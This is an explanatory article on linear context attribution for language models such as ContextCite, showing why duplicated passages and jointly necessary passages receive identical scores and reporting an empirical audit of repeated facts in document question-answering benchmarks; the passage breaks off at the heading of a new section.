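# How Linear Context Attribution Fails When Passages Repeat Each Other or Are Needed Together

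## What does a linear surrogate assume about the passages in a prompt?

Context attribution scores each part of a prompt by how much it caused a language model's answer. It is mostly needed in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search system finds documents related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. The user can see which documents were added, but not which ones the answer depended on. Knowing this makes it easier to check a claim or find the document that caused a wrong answer.

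A typical case comes from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from more than one document. One question asks for an artist who worked with the rock band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The prompt's short documents include a biography of the musician Steven Wilson, an entry on his album *Grace for Drowning*, and unhelpful entries on King Crimson recordings. Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, answered with Wilson and named the album. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, then scored every sentence of the prompt. The sentence introducing the album as Wilson's second solo record scored highest (1.82), followed by the sentence with its release date (1.79), a sentence from Wilson's biography (1.71) and the sentence that lists King Crimson among the acts he has worked with (1.46).

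In this example, each sentence is a source, meaning a unit of the context that an experimenter can delete. Whole passages or single words can also be sources. An ablation mask is a vector $v$ with one entry per source, where 0 removes the source and 1 keeps it. With $d$ sources there are $2^d$ masks, from the full context (all ones) to the question alone (all zeros). The value function $f(v)$ is the number the experimenter records for each mask, usually the probability of the original answer, its logarithm or its logit. The experimenter can compute this probability without generating new text, by feeding the model the shortened prompt followed by the original answer and multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

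### How ContextCite computes its scores

ContextCite fits a surrogate, a simple formula that predicts $f(v)$ from $v$. This surrogate is linear, meaning that its prediction is a constant plus one weight for each source kept.

The procedure first samples $n$ masks uniformly from all $2^d$, which is the same as tossing a fair coin for each source, so a typical mask removes about half of the context. For each mask, the program deletes the tokens of the removed sources and computes the probability $p$ of the original answer. It then converts $p$ to the logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which suits regression better because it has no upper or lower bound.

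The next step fits the weights by LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights:

$$\min_{b,\,w}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(f(v^{(k)})-b-\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i v_i^{(k)}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|$$

The fitted weight $w_i$ is the score of source $i$. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set the penalty strength $\lambda$ to 0.01. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, which fits their finding that only a few sources are usually relevant, even in long contexts. They counted a source as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of the attributed statement by a factor of at least two.

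Sparsity also reduces the number of masks the method needs. In theory that number grows with $k\log d$, where $k$ is the number of sources that matter, and in practice 32 masks were often enough. In one worked example, the question was about the weather in Antarctica and the context had 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the measured values fell into four clusters, according to which of the two a mask had kept. Removing both lowered the measured value by about the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, so a linear fit to 32 masks worked well. Using 32 masks takes 32 extra passes through the model, which can run in parallel and be reused for every sentence of the same answer.

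Most of this design is older than ContextCite. LIME, a 2016 method for explaining classifiers, also fits a sparse linear model to the effects of deleting input features, but it gives more weight to masks that delete little of the input. ContextCite weights all masks equally, so its scores describe the model's behaviour over every subset of the context, not only those near the full prompt.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues presented ContextCite at NeurIPS in 2024, and it is still a standard baseline in 2026. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares it with three other methods. *Tokengeist* (2026), a paper on tracing attributions through long agent conversations, uses it with 64 masks, and *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses it with 128 masks on long documents. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*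 (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) lists surrogates among the existing approaches and notes that such heuristics have no formal guarantees of accuracy and can fail when pieces of context interact nonlinearly.

### Additivity and interactions

The assumption behind the scores is additivity:

$$f(v)\approx b+\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i v_i$$

Put another way, for every set $S$ of other sources,

$$f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)=w_i$$

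where $f(S)$ means the value with only the sources in $S$ kept. A source adds the same amount whatever else is present. For the King Crimson question, the sentence with the album's release date would have to raise the answer's logit by the same amount whether or not the prompt also says whose album it is. The assumption compresses a great deal. HotpotQA prompts average 42 sentences, which allow about 4.4 trillion masks, and the surrogate describes all of them with 43 numbers.

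The simplest test of additivity takes two sources, A and B, and computes a second difference:

$$f(\text{both})-f(\text{A only})-f(\text{B only})+f(\text{neither})$$

The result is zero if the joint effect equals the sum of the two separate effects. Any difference between them is an interaction. The invented values below show what its sign means, with $f$ as the probability of the answer.

| Sources A and B | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Second difference |
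|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Jointly necessary | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.8 |

Sources are redundant when any one of them is enough to support the answer. Once A is in the prompt, B adds nothing, so the second difference is negative. Jointly necessary sources support the answer only when all of them are present. In that case B adds nothing without A, and the second difference is positive.

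The measure comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how the members of a group contribute to a joint result. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, trace it to the game theorist Guillermo Owen, who averaged it over all the sets of other players that might be present. The sign can depend on which other players are present. One of their examples is a majority vote among three players, which corresponds to an answer that needs any two of three sources. When the third source is absent, the answer needs both of the others, and their second difference is +1. When the third source is present, either of the others is enough, and the second difference is −1. The average is zero, even though the sources do not act independently.

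Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected linearity to break down where many sources contain the same information. They also noted that deletion can itself create dependencies. If a sentence about Charlie precedes one that begins with "He", removing the first may make the second refer to somebody else. The effect of the second sentence then depends on whether the first is present, even if the model responds sensibly to each prompt.

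### Necessary and sufficient sources

Second differences describe pairs of sources. For larger groups, we can ask whether the answer survives a deletion, judged by a fixed rule such as whether the model still answers correctly. A set of sources is sufficient if the answer survives with only that set in the context, and necessary if the answer fails when that set is removed from the full context. A set is therefore necessary exactly when the sources outside it are insufficient.

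If two sources are redundant and nothing else in the prompt contains the fact, either source is sufficient and neither is necessary, but at least one must be present. If two sources are jointly necessary, each is necessary and neither is sufficient without the other.

Trinh and colleagues measured sufficiency and necessity by comparing accuracy with no context, with the full context, with only the highest-scoring sources for each question, and with those sources removed. Sufficiency is the share of the full context's accuracy gain over no context that the top sources recover alone, and necessity is the share lost when they are removed. They tested Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions with six context segments each. ContextCite's top segment alone recovered 57% of the gain, but removing it lost only 7%. Two of the other three methods produced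 nearly the same gap, which suggests that it comes more from the contexts than from ContextCite. Trinh and colleagues interpret high sufficiency with low necessity as a sign that the remaining segments can supply the same information.

Yuan and colleagues point out that if two regions of a document state the same fact, removing one, the other or both cannot show which of them the model used. Removal can only show whether the answer depends on a particular region or on the fact wherever it appears.

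### Causing an answer and supporting it

A source can support an answer without having caused it. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which identifies sources that influenced its production. They defined contributive attribution for training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the prompt.

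Corroboration depends only on the texts, so it stays the same for any model that produces the same statement, while causation also depends on the model. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked the larger Llama-3-70B the King Crimson question, it gave the same answer, but the sentence listing King Crimson among Wilson's collaborators rose from fourth place to second.

Either kind of attribution can hold without the other. If a model misreads a passage and states something false, the passage caused the statement but does not support it. If a model learned a fact in training, a passage that states the fact supports the answer, but deleting the passage may not change the answer. Trinh and colleagues stress that a near-zero score is therefore ambiguous, since the passage may be irrelevant or the model may have been able to answer without it.

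The citations a model writes into its own answer are a poor guide to which passages caused that answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57% of citations did not reflect reliance on the cited document. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a small open-weight model five retrieved passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then appended four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The Ledger article was still in the prompt and the answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the cartoon summary. Across 371 claims from a set of real search queries, 52 citations (14%) moved to the passage with the planted words. The rate was only 2.9%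 on a dataset of web passages, so the problem varies considerably with the material.

### Checking the scores

The most direct alternative to a surrogate is the leave-one-out score, the change in the value function when one source disappears from the full context. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write it for a source $s_i$, context $C$, question $Q$ and answer $R$ as

$$\log p(R\mid Q,C)-\log p(R\mid Q,C\setminus\{s_i\})$$

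It needs one pass through the model per source and one more for the full context. It also offers some evidence for additivity. On HotpotQA, the score for deleting a whole paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. A correlation across many paragraphs can be that high even if a few paragraphs' scores are far from the sum, so the result supports additivity as a common pattern but doesn't show that it always holds.

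Two measures test how well a surrogate predicts deletions in general. Faithfulness, or $R^2$, is the share of the value function's variance over random masks that the surrogate predicts:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_v\big(f(v)-\hat f(v)\big)^2}{\sum_v\big(f(v)-\bar f\big)^2}$$

where $\hat f$ is the prediction and $\bar f$ the mean value. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted effects of random masks and their actual effects, where the prediction is the sum of the scores of the sources kept. Since it compares only ranks, LDS overlooks any error that leaves the order of the masks intact.

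Trinh and colleagues measured an LDS between 0.77 and 0.97 for ContextCite, the highest of the four methods they compared in every combination of three models and three datasets. They caution that LDS favours methods of this type because it tests the same kind of random deletion that the surrogate was fitted to. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that LDS was lower when the sources were single words instead of sentences, and suggested that stronger dependencies between words might be one reason. They advise users to hold back a few masks and check the surrogate against them before trusting its scores.

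What the weights measure when additivity fails has an exact answer. Under uniform masks, the weight that least squares gives a source without the LASSO penalty equals its Banzhaf value, the average effect of adding the source over all sets of the others:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{2^{d-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all sources. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, give a short proof. Over the full set of masks the presence of one source is uncorrelated with the presence of any other, so each weight is just the mean value with the source kept minus the mean value with it removed. If additivity holds, every difference in the sum is the same number. If it does not, the weight averages differences that may vary in size and even in sign.

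## Why does it score duplicated passages and jointly needed passages alike?

A linear weight averages a source's effect over many contexts, so sources that behave very differently can receive the same weight. Suppose the question is where the architect of a city museum was born. In one prompt, two encyclopedia entries both state the birthplace, so either is enough. In another, one passage names the architect and a second gives that person's birthplace without mentioning the museum, so the answer needs both. In the simplest version of each case, a linear surrogate gives all four passages a score of 1/2.

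The two cases call for different actions. A user checking the answer can read either passage when they are duplicates, but must read both when they are jointly needed. Deleting one passage removes the answer only in the second case.

### The fit for two passages

Let $f$ be 1 when the prompt supports the answer and 0 when it does not. With duplicates, $f=1$ if either passage is present, which is logical OR. With jointly necessary passages, $f=1$ only if both are present, which is logical AND. The table shows the least-squares prediction next to the true value for each of the four masks.

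| Passages kept | OR: $f$ | OR: predicted | AND: $f$ | AND: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| A only | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B only | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

Each weight is the mean of $f$ with the passage kept minus the mean with it removed. For OR, the two masks that keep A average 1 and the two that remove it average 1/2. For AND, the averages are 1/2 and 0. The difference is 1/2 both times, and B gets the same weight by symmetry. Only the intercept differs:

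$$\hat f_{\text{OR}}=\tfrac14+\tfrac12 v_A+\tfrac12 v_B\qquad\qquad \hat f_{\text{AND}}=-\tfrac14+\tfrac12 v_A+\tfrac12 v_B$$

The usual checks on the fit also give the same results in both cases. Every prediction in the table is off by 1/4, so the mean squared error is 1/16. The variance of $f$ is 3/16, which gives $R^2=2/3$. The LDS over the four masks is $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82. That value would not look unusual, since it lies within the range that Trinh and colleagues measured for ContextCite on real prompts.

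The tie does not depend on using 0 and 1. ContextCite fits logits, which are infinite at those values, so suppose the answer's probability is 0.98 when the prompt supports it and 0.02 when it does not. The logits are then 3.89 and −3.89. In both cases, each passage gets a weight of 3.89, half the difference between the logits. $R^2$ and LDS stay the same because the change only stretches and shifts $f$.

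The line has only three coefficients to describe four values, so it cannot capture their second difference, $D$, which here is −1 for OR and +1 for AND. For any two-source value function, the least-squares line has an error of $D/4$ when both sources are present or both are absent, and $-D/4$ when only one is present. $R^2$ squares these errors and so discards the sign of $D$, which distinguishes redundancy from joint necessity.

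The sign of the interaction can still be recovered from the measurements. The line's prediction for the full context is too high in the OR case and too low in the AND case. The intercept also reveals the sign, because it is the line's prediction for the question alone, and one extra pass through the model gives the true value to compare it with. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues return only the weights as scores, without the intercept. In a prompt with dozens of sources, the intercept also includes errors from every other interaction, so it no longer identifies a particular pair.

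Other cases also produce weights of 1/2. Two passages each get this weight if each adds 1/2 regardless of the other, and the linear fit then has an $R^2$ of 1. Three passages each get it if any two of them are enough, with an $R^2$ of 3/4.

### Why the tie is exact

OR and AND are mirror images. OR is 0 only when every source is absent, and AND is 1 only when every source is present. Game theorists call such a pair duals. The dual of a value function $f$ over the set $N$ of all sources is

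$$f^*(S)=f(N)-f(N\setminus S)$$

In *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, Abe (2026) explains it through voting. A group wins in the dual game if it can block everyone else from winning in the original. Abe also proves that if any one member is enough to win the original game, winning the dual requires all of them.

Adding source $i$ to a set $S$ in the dual has a simple counterpart in the original:

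$$f^*(S\cup\{i\})-f^*(S)=f(N\setminus S)-f\big(N\setminus(S\cup\{i\})\big)$$

The right-hand side is the effect of adding $i$ to all the other sources that are not in $S$. Under uniform masks, that set is as likely as $S$, so the average effect of $i$ is the same in both functions. Every value function therefore has the same linear weights as its dual, however many sources it has.

So even when one passage scores far above the others, its score doesn't show whether the answer depends on it. Suppose an answer needs passage A and at least one of B and C. The weights are 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. Now suppose instead that A alone is enough, and so are B and C together. These two functions are duals, so the weights are again 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Deleting A from the full context destroys the answer in the first case but changes nothing in the second.

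A linear fit still tends to give the highest scores to the group of passages that matters. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derived exact LIME coefficients for rules that require several words to all be present, and found large positive coefficients for the words in the rule and small ones for the rest. A reader can tell from such scores which words matter, but not whether they are all needed or can replace each other.

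### Larger groups

With $k$ copies of a fact, adding one changes $f$ only if the other $k-1$ are absent. With $k$ jointly necessary passages, adding one changes $f$ only if the other $k-1$ are present. Both events have probability $1/2^{k-1}$, so every source gets that weight in both cases.

The fit also gets worse as the group grows. Marichal and Mathonet show that the $R^2$ of the best linear fit is the sum of the squared correlations between $f$ and each mask entry. Here each squared correlation is $1/(2^k-1)$, and so

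$$R^2=\frac{k}{2^k-1}$$

The next table adds the LDS over all masks and the expected number of decisive masks in a sample of 32. A mask is decisive if it removes every copy (for OR) or keeps every necessary passage (for AND), since $f$ has the same value on all other masks.

| Sources $k$ | Weight of each | $R^2$ | LDS | Decisive masks in 32 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 8 | 0.01% |
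| 3 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 4 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 2 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 1 | 36% |

A passage would get a weight of 1 if it alone contained the fact, but each of five copies gets only 0.0625, for a total of 0.31. A minor passage that adds 0.1 in every context would rank above all five. The fitted line also predicts that $f$ would be 0.81 if every copy were removed, when the true value is 0.

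The decisive mask has probability $1/2^k$ regardless of context length. With five sources ($k = 5$), a sample of 32 masks has a 36% chance of containing no decisive mask, in which case every measured value is the same and every weight is zero. Holding back a few masks to test the surrogate, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues advise, would probably not expose the problem, because eight new masks have a 78% chance of containing no decisive one. A better safeguard is to take measurements with the full context and with the question alone, since one of the two is always decisive and each takes a single pass.

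A sample with exactly one decisive mask causes a different error. Suppose an answer from ContextCite's 98-sentence Antarctica context needed five sentences together, and only one mask in the sample kept all five. That mask would also keep about 46 of the other 93 sentences. Because the answer appears only under this mask, all 51 sentences correlate with the answer about equally, and the small differences depend on how often each sentence was present in the other masks. The regression therefore can't reliably distinguish the five needed sentences from the other 46. The same happens with five duplicates when only one mask removes them all, along with about half of the other sentences.

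The L1 penalty in LASSO does not distinguish duplicated passages from jointly needed ones, and it can give every source in either kind of group a weight of zero. With many uniform masks, LASSO moves each least-squares weight towards zero by $4\lambda$ and stops at zero. (The factor of 4 appears because a mask entry has variance 1/4.) ContextCite sets $\lambda=0.01$, so each weight shrinks by up to 0.04. If $f$ runs from 0 to 1, each source in a group of five keeps a weight of 0.0225, while each source in a group of six gets exactly zero. On the logit scale with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98, the weights stay above zero for groups of up to eight sources and reach zero at nine. Once the weights are zero, copies of a decisive fact get the same score as irrelevant text.

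The evidence for using a sparse model has a related weakness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the relevant sources by deleting them one at a time. This method misses exact duplicates, so it can make a context look sparser than it is.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley scores

Other attribution scores treat the two cases differently.

| Score | Each of $k$ duplicates | Each of $k$ jointly necessary sources |
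|---|---|---|
| Linear weight | $1/2^{k-1}$ | $1/2^{k-1}$ |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | $1/k$ | $1/k$ |

Leave-one-out scores fully distinguish duplicated passages from jointly needed ones, but they give a duplicate the same zero as an irrelevant passage. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents. When every role has an identical clone, removing one agent changes nothing because its clone does the same work. The scores for jointly necessary sources are too high, adding up to $k$ although $f$ rises only from 0 to 1.

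Researchers still work on leave-one-out despite these weaknesses. In November 2026, Liaw and colleagues developed a faster way to estimate all the scores at once, although the score being estimated for a duplicated passage is still zero. As the permitted error shrinks, the number of arithmetic operations grows in proportion to the inverse of the error, compared with the inverse squared for the direct method they use as a baseline.

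The Shapley value avoids that zero by averaging over contexts of every size. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, write it in a form equivalent to

$$\phi_i=\frac1d\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

We can picture this by adding the sources to the prompt one at a time in random order and crediting each with the change it makes. Among $k$ duplicates, the first one added gets all the credit because the later ones change nothing. When $k$ sources are jointly necessary, the last one added gets all the credit. Each source is equally likely to be first or last, so its average credit is $1/k$ in both cases.

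The Shapley values always add up to the total change in $f$, so the scores in a large group shrink more slowly than in a linear fit. Five duplicates get 0.2 each instead of 0.0625. But duplicated and jointly needed passages still tie, and as generally as before, because a game and its dual always have the same Shapley values, as *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) states. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that the Shapley value cannot detect redundancy, using two identical models that each get 1/2 although either could replace the other.

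Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) proposes using Shapley values to value the documents behind an AI-written summary, and counts the low value of duplicates as an advantage because it encourages publishers to produce something unique. However, the formula gives five indispensable documents the same low value as five duplicates, even though any one of their publishers could make the answer impossible by withdrawing. The equal scores also limit the Shapley value as a benchmark. *MaxShapley* (2025) uses full Shapley values as the reference for comparing source-crediting methods on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, another collection of questions that require several documents. Close agreement with that reference does not show that a method can distinguish jointly needed passages from duplicated ones.

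Kernel SHAP, the usual shortcut for estimating Shapley values, is itself a weighted linear regression. It gives the same weight to a mask that keeps three sources as to one that removes three, so it preserves the symmetry between OR and AND. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on real prompts, deleting ContextCite's top-ranked sources lowered the answer's log-probability more than deleting Kernel SHAP's, especially with few masks.

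Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, use a general form that covers all three scores in the table. It averages a source's effect over the contexts of each size, then takes a weighted average over the sizes. If the prompt contains only the $k$ sources in question, a duplicate has an effect only in a context of size 0, and a jointly necessary source only in one of size $k-1$. A duplicate's score is therefore the weight that the method places on size 0, and a jointly necessary source's score is the weight on size $k-1$. Shapley values and uniform masks weight these two sizes equally, while leave-one-out puts all its weight on size $k-1$.

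Nagarajan and colleagues also study the least core, a rule that does not use averaging. It divides the total among the sources to minimize the largest shortfall between any group's share and what that group could achieve alone. With $k$ duplicates, each gets a share of $1/k$, with an unavoidable shortfall of $1-1/k$, since any single copy could have produced the whole answer. When sources are jointly necessary, the shortfall is zero, and any division without negative shares is acceptable, including an equal one. The shares can therefore be the same in both cases, but the shortfall differs.

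### Changing how many sources each mask keeps

The tie under random masks depends on the fair coin. Suppose that each source stays in the prompt with probability $q$, independently of the others. Marichal and Mathonet proved that each weight in the best linear fit is then the source's expected effect under those same masks. For duplicates, this is the probability that the other $k-1$ copies are all absent. For jointly necessary sources, it is the probability that the other $k-1$ are all present. It follows that

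$$w_{\text{OR}}=(1-q)^{k-1}\qquad\qquad w_{\text{AND}}=q^{k-1}$$

These are equal only at $q=1/2$.

| Keep rate $q$ | OR, $k=2$ | AND, $k=2$ | OR, $k=5$ | AND, $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4096 | 0.0016 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0016 | 0.4096 |

As $q$ approaches 1, the weights approach the leave-one-out scores, which are 0 for a duplicate and 1 for a jointly necessary source. As $q$ approaches 0, they approach the effect of adding a source to an empty context, which is 1 for a duplicate and 0 for a jointly necessary source. The quality of the linear fit also depends on $q$. At $q=0.8$, $R^2$ is 0.89 for two jointly necessary sources but only 0.33 for two duplicates.

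One run at an uneven rate is not enough to tell how a passage contributes, because a weight of 0.2 at $q=0.8$ might belong to one of two duplicates or to a passage with a small but constant effect. Comparing two rates is more informative, because as $q$ rises, the weight of a duplicate falls, the weight of a jointly necessary passage rises, and the weight of an additive passage stays the same. This test can still misclassify mixed cases. If any two of three passages are enough, each has a weight of $2q(1-q)$, which is 0.32 at both $q=0.2$ and $q=0.8$, so the passages look additive.

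The formulas also show why Shapley values tie. Marichal and Mathonet show that the Shapley value is the average of these weights over all keep rates from 0 to 1, and $(1-q)^{k-1}$ and $q^{k-1}$ both average to $1/k$ over that range.

Related effects appear in work on training data. *Datamodels* (2022) fits linear surrogates that predict how an image classifier will treat a test image from which training images it saw. In one example, surrogates fitted to random 10% subsets of the training data identified near-duplicates of the test image that surrogates fitted to 50% subsets missed. The paper attributes this to large subsets nearly always containing some member of a big group of similar images, so that no single member seems to matter. If five near-duplicates behaved exactly like an OR, lowering the keep rate from 50% to 10% would raise each one's weight from 0.06 to 0.66. In other cases,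 the larger subsets found similar images that the smaller ones missed, and the paper notes that a precise theory of the subset size is still lacking.

Nagarajan and colleagues show something similar for image classifiers. If a feature's average effect never grows as the context gets larger, putting more weight on larger contexts cannot raise its score. Duplicates meet that condition. They also caution that weighting large contexts heavily may not produce a better explanation, because it can hide a feature that gives real support in smaller ones. LIME gives more weight to masks that delete little, which has a similar effect to a high keep rate, so it would tend to score jointly necessary passages higher than duplicates.

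No single rate of keeping passages, $q$, suits both duplicated and jointly necessary passages. At $q=0.8$, a mask removes all of five duplicates only once in 3,125 draws on average, and at $q=0.2$ it keeps all of five jointly necessary passages just as rarely.

### Why this is not collinearity

The variables in this regression are the mask entries, and a separate coin toss determines each one. Their expected correlation is therefore zero, however similar the passages are, so duplicate passages do not make the variables collinear. Collinearity is the usual explanation when a regression splits credit between two variables that contain the same information. Collinear variables rise and fall together in the data, so many combinations of weights fit about equally well and the estimates are unstable.

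Collinearity also has different symptoms. It typically makes weights unreliable but still allows good predictions for new data of the same kind. Here, the weights get closer to 1/2 as more masks are used, but the predictions are still off by 1/4. In a small sample, such as 32 masks, the mask entries are somewhat correlated by chance, but this correlation fades as the sample grows.

Overlap between texts makes $f$ an OR, but it does not make the masks dependent, so statistical remedies for correlated variables do not address it. Overlap and dependence are easy to confuse. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) adapt Kernel SHAP to retrieved documents and leave out one of its steps because, they say, documents often overlap in content and so violate the step's independence assumption.

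Dropping one of two collinear variables from a regression, a standard remedy for collinearity, shifts its weight to the other. Under uniform masks, however, a least-squares fit to only some of the variables still gives Banzhaf values, as Marichal and Mathonet (2012) show in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions*. If the experimenter keeps deleting B at random but leaves it out of the regression, A's weight therefore stays at 1/2 for both OR and AND.

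A's weight does differ between the two cases when B is held fixed. If B is always in the prompt, A's weight is 0 when the passages are duplicates and 1 when the answer needs both. If B is always absent, these values are reversed.

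## What happens to attributions when real documents repeat a fact?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues only hypothesized that duplicated information breaks linearity. How much duplication matters in practice depends on how often real documents repeat the facts that answers need, and on how models respond to the repetition. In October 2026, Yuan and colleagues measured both in long documents that combine text, tables and charts.

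### How often documents repeat a fact

The audit covers 420 questions from two benchmarks. MMLongBench-Doc consists of questions about long PDF files. In MMDocRAG, each question comes with 15 candidate text and image quotes, and a system must cite the ones that support its answer. Both benchmarks label certain pages or quotes as the correct ("gold") evidence and give credit only for those locations.

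Yuan and colleagues split each reference answer into fact units, the separate facts it requires. A fact unit's equivalent evidence set contains every region that establishes the fact by itself, whether or not that region is in the gold evidence. A strict copy is a region in this set that is outside the gold evidence. The set excludes looser restatements and regions that establish the fact only in combination. In one MMDocRAG question, the gold evidence is a table of test scores for the language models BERT and SenseBERT, and a candidate text passage gives the same overall scores. The passage is a strict copy, but the original scoring counted every citation of it as an error.

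Of the MMLongBench-Doc test questions, 19.5% (30 of 154) had a strict copy outside the gold evidence. In MMDocRAG, a candidate outside the gold evidence supplied a required fact by itself in 28% of questions. The rate varied by document type. In the combined test and development samples, 14 of 26 questions about financial reports had a copy, but only 1 of 24 about tutorials and workshops did. Copies are often in a different medium from the original, most commonly a sentence that restates a value from a chart.

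These rates are probably too low. The language model Claude made all the annotations, mainly by searching the text of each document, so it could miss facts that appear only in pictures. Two people independently re-annotated 30 questions from each benchmark without seeing Claude's labels. They confirmed nearly all the copies it had found, but among the 15 questions in each benchmark that it had labeled as having no copies, one reviewer found copies in two and the other in three. Correcting for these misses raises the rates to 30–33% for MMLongBench-Doc and 34–36% for MMDocRAG. The correction is imprecise, because the 95% interval for a miss rate of 2 in 15 runs from 4% to 38%, which would put the MMLongBench-Doc rate between about 22% and 50%. A separate development sample from MMLongBench-Doc had a rate of 43%.

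Repetition affects attribution only if several copies of a fact reach the prompt together, and they often do. A standard keyword search returned both a gold page and a copy in its top five results for half of the 48 MMLongBench-Doc questions where another page repeated the fact. In MMDocRAG, 24% of the candidate lists contained a gold quote and another quote for the same fact.

Ignoring copies also distorts systems' scores. When a copy of the fact appeared on another page, counting only gold pages understated by 13 to 24 percentage points how often a search system's top result contained the fact. Giving credit for copies reversed 11% of the pairwise rankings among the 65 stronger MMDocRAG systems, but the top system stayed the same.

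### Masking one region and masking every copy

Yuan and colleagues separate three questions about a region that contains a needed fact:

- Is this region necessary for the answer?
- Does the answer depend on the fact, wherever it appears?
- Which copy did the model read?

Masking the region alone tests whether that region is necessary, but testing whether the answer depends on the fact requires masking the whole equivalent evidence set. The two tests are the same when the fact appears only once, so it is easy to overlook the difference when the fact appears twice.

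To measure the difference, they selected 59 fact units with copies and 98 controls whose key words or numbers appeared only in the gold region. In 56 of the 59, the copies were on a different page from the gold region. The main experiment used these 56 and the controls. Each input had six pages, made up of the gold pages, any copy pages and distractors. Three models read the pages as images, with grey boxes over the masked lines. A fourth, Qwen3-4B, read the text, with a placeholder for each masked passage.

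The table includes only questions that have copies and that the model answered correctly when nothing was masked. "Missed dependence" is the share of these answers that stayed correct when the gold region was masked but became wrong when every known instance of the fact was masked.

| Model | Answers | Correct with gold region masked | Correct with all instances masked | Missed dependence (95% interval) |
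|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% (37–75) |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% (27–67) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% (23–59) |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% (38–76) |

Masking only the gold region (the one labeled correct in the benchmark) left 76–94% of the answers correct. For 41–56% of the answers, a dependence on the fact showed up only when the mask covered every instance. Random masks of the same area changed only 4–10% of answers, so the loss of page content in general does not explain the result. The text model also kept 76% of its correct answers when the mask covered the copies and left the gold region visible, so on average the gold region was no more necessary than its copies.

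The test is valid only if a mask removes the fact. Before running the models, Yuan and colleagues required that at most 20% of control answers survive masking of the gold region, not counting controls that a model could answer without the document. Qwen2.5-VL (14.0%) and Qwen3-4B (11.6%) met this criterion, but InternVL3 (20.4%) and GPT-6.1 (28.4%) did not, so by the study's own rule the masking is not validated for those two models. For 8 of InternVL3's 11 surviving answers and 14 of GPT-6.1's 19, the fact was still somewhere in the input, such as in a picture or on another page, which suggests that most of these answers survived because of repetition that the selection of controls had missed. When a question with known copies also has an undetected one, the answer survives both masks, so the test underestimates the missed dependence.

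The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Each estimate is based on only 25 to 32 answers, and only 81 of the 154 six-page inputs came from the independent test sample. On those 81, missed dependence was still 40–55%. Removing another 19 inputs used to develop an automatic copy detector lowered it to 33–44%, and the interval for the text model then reached zero. The percentages also apply only to prompts that contain a copy, so they do not estimate how often single-region masking fails across all questions about documents.

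The same mistake can make a safety check reject good answers. EVICT, a 2026 method, masks the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if masking does not change it. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the gold region, this rule would withhold 86% of its correct answers when the fact was repeated, compared with 16% for controls. The rate in deployed systems is unknown. When Yuan and colleagues asked the model to mark its own evidence, only 18% of the usable boxes overlapped any instance of the fact, so the result mostly reflected errors in locating the evidence.

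### Repeated facts in a benchmark built by masking

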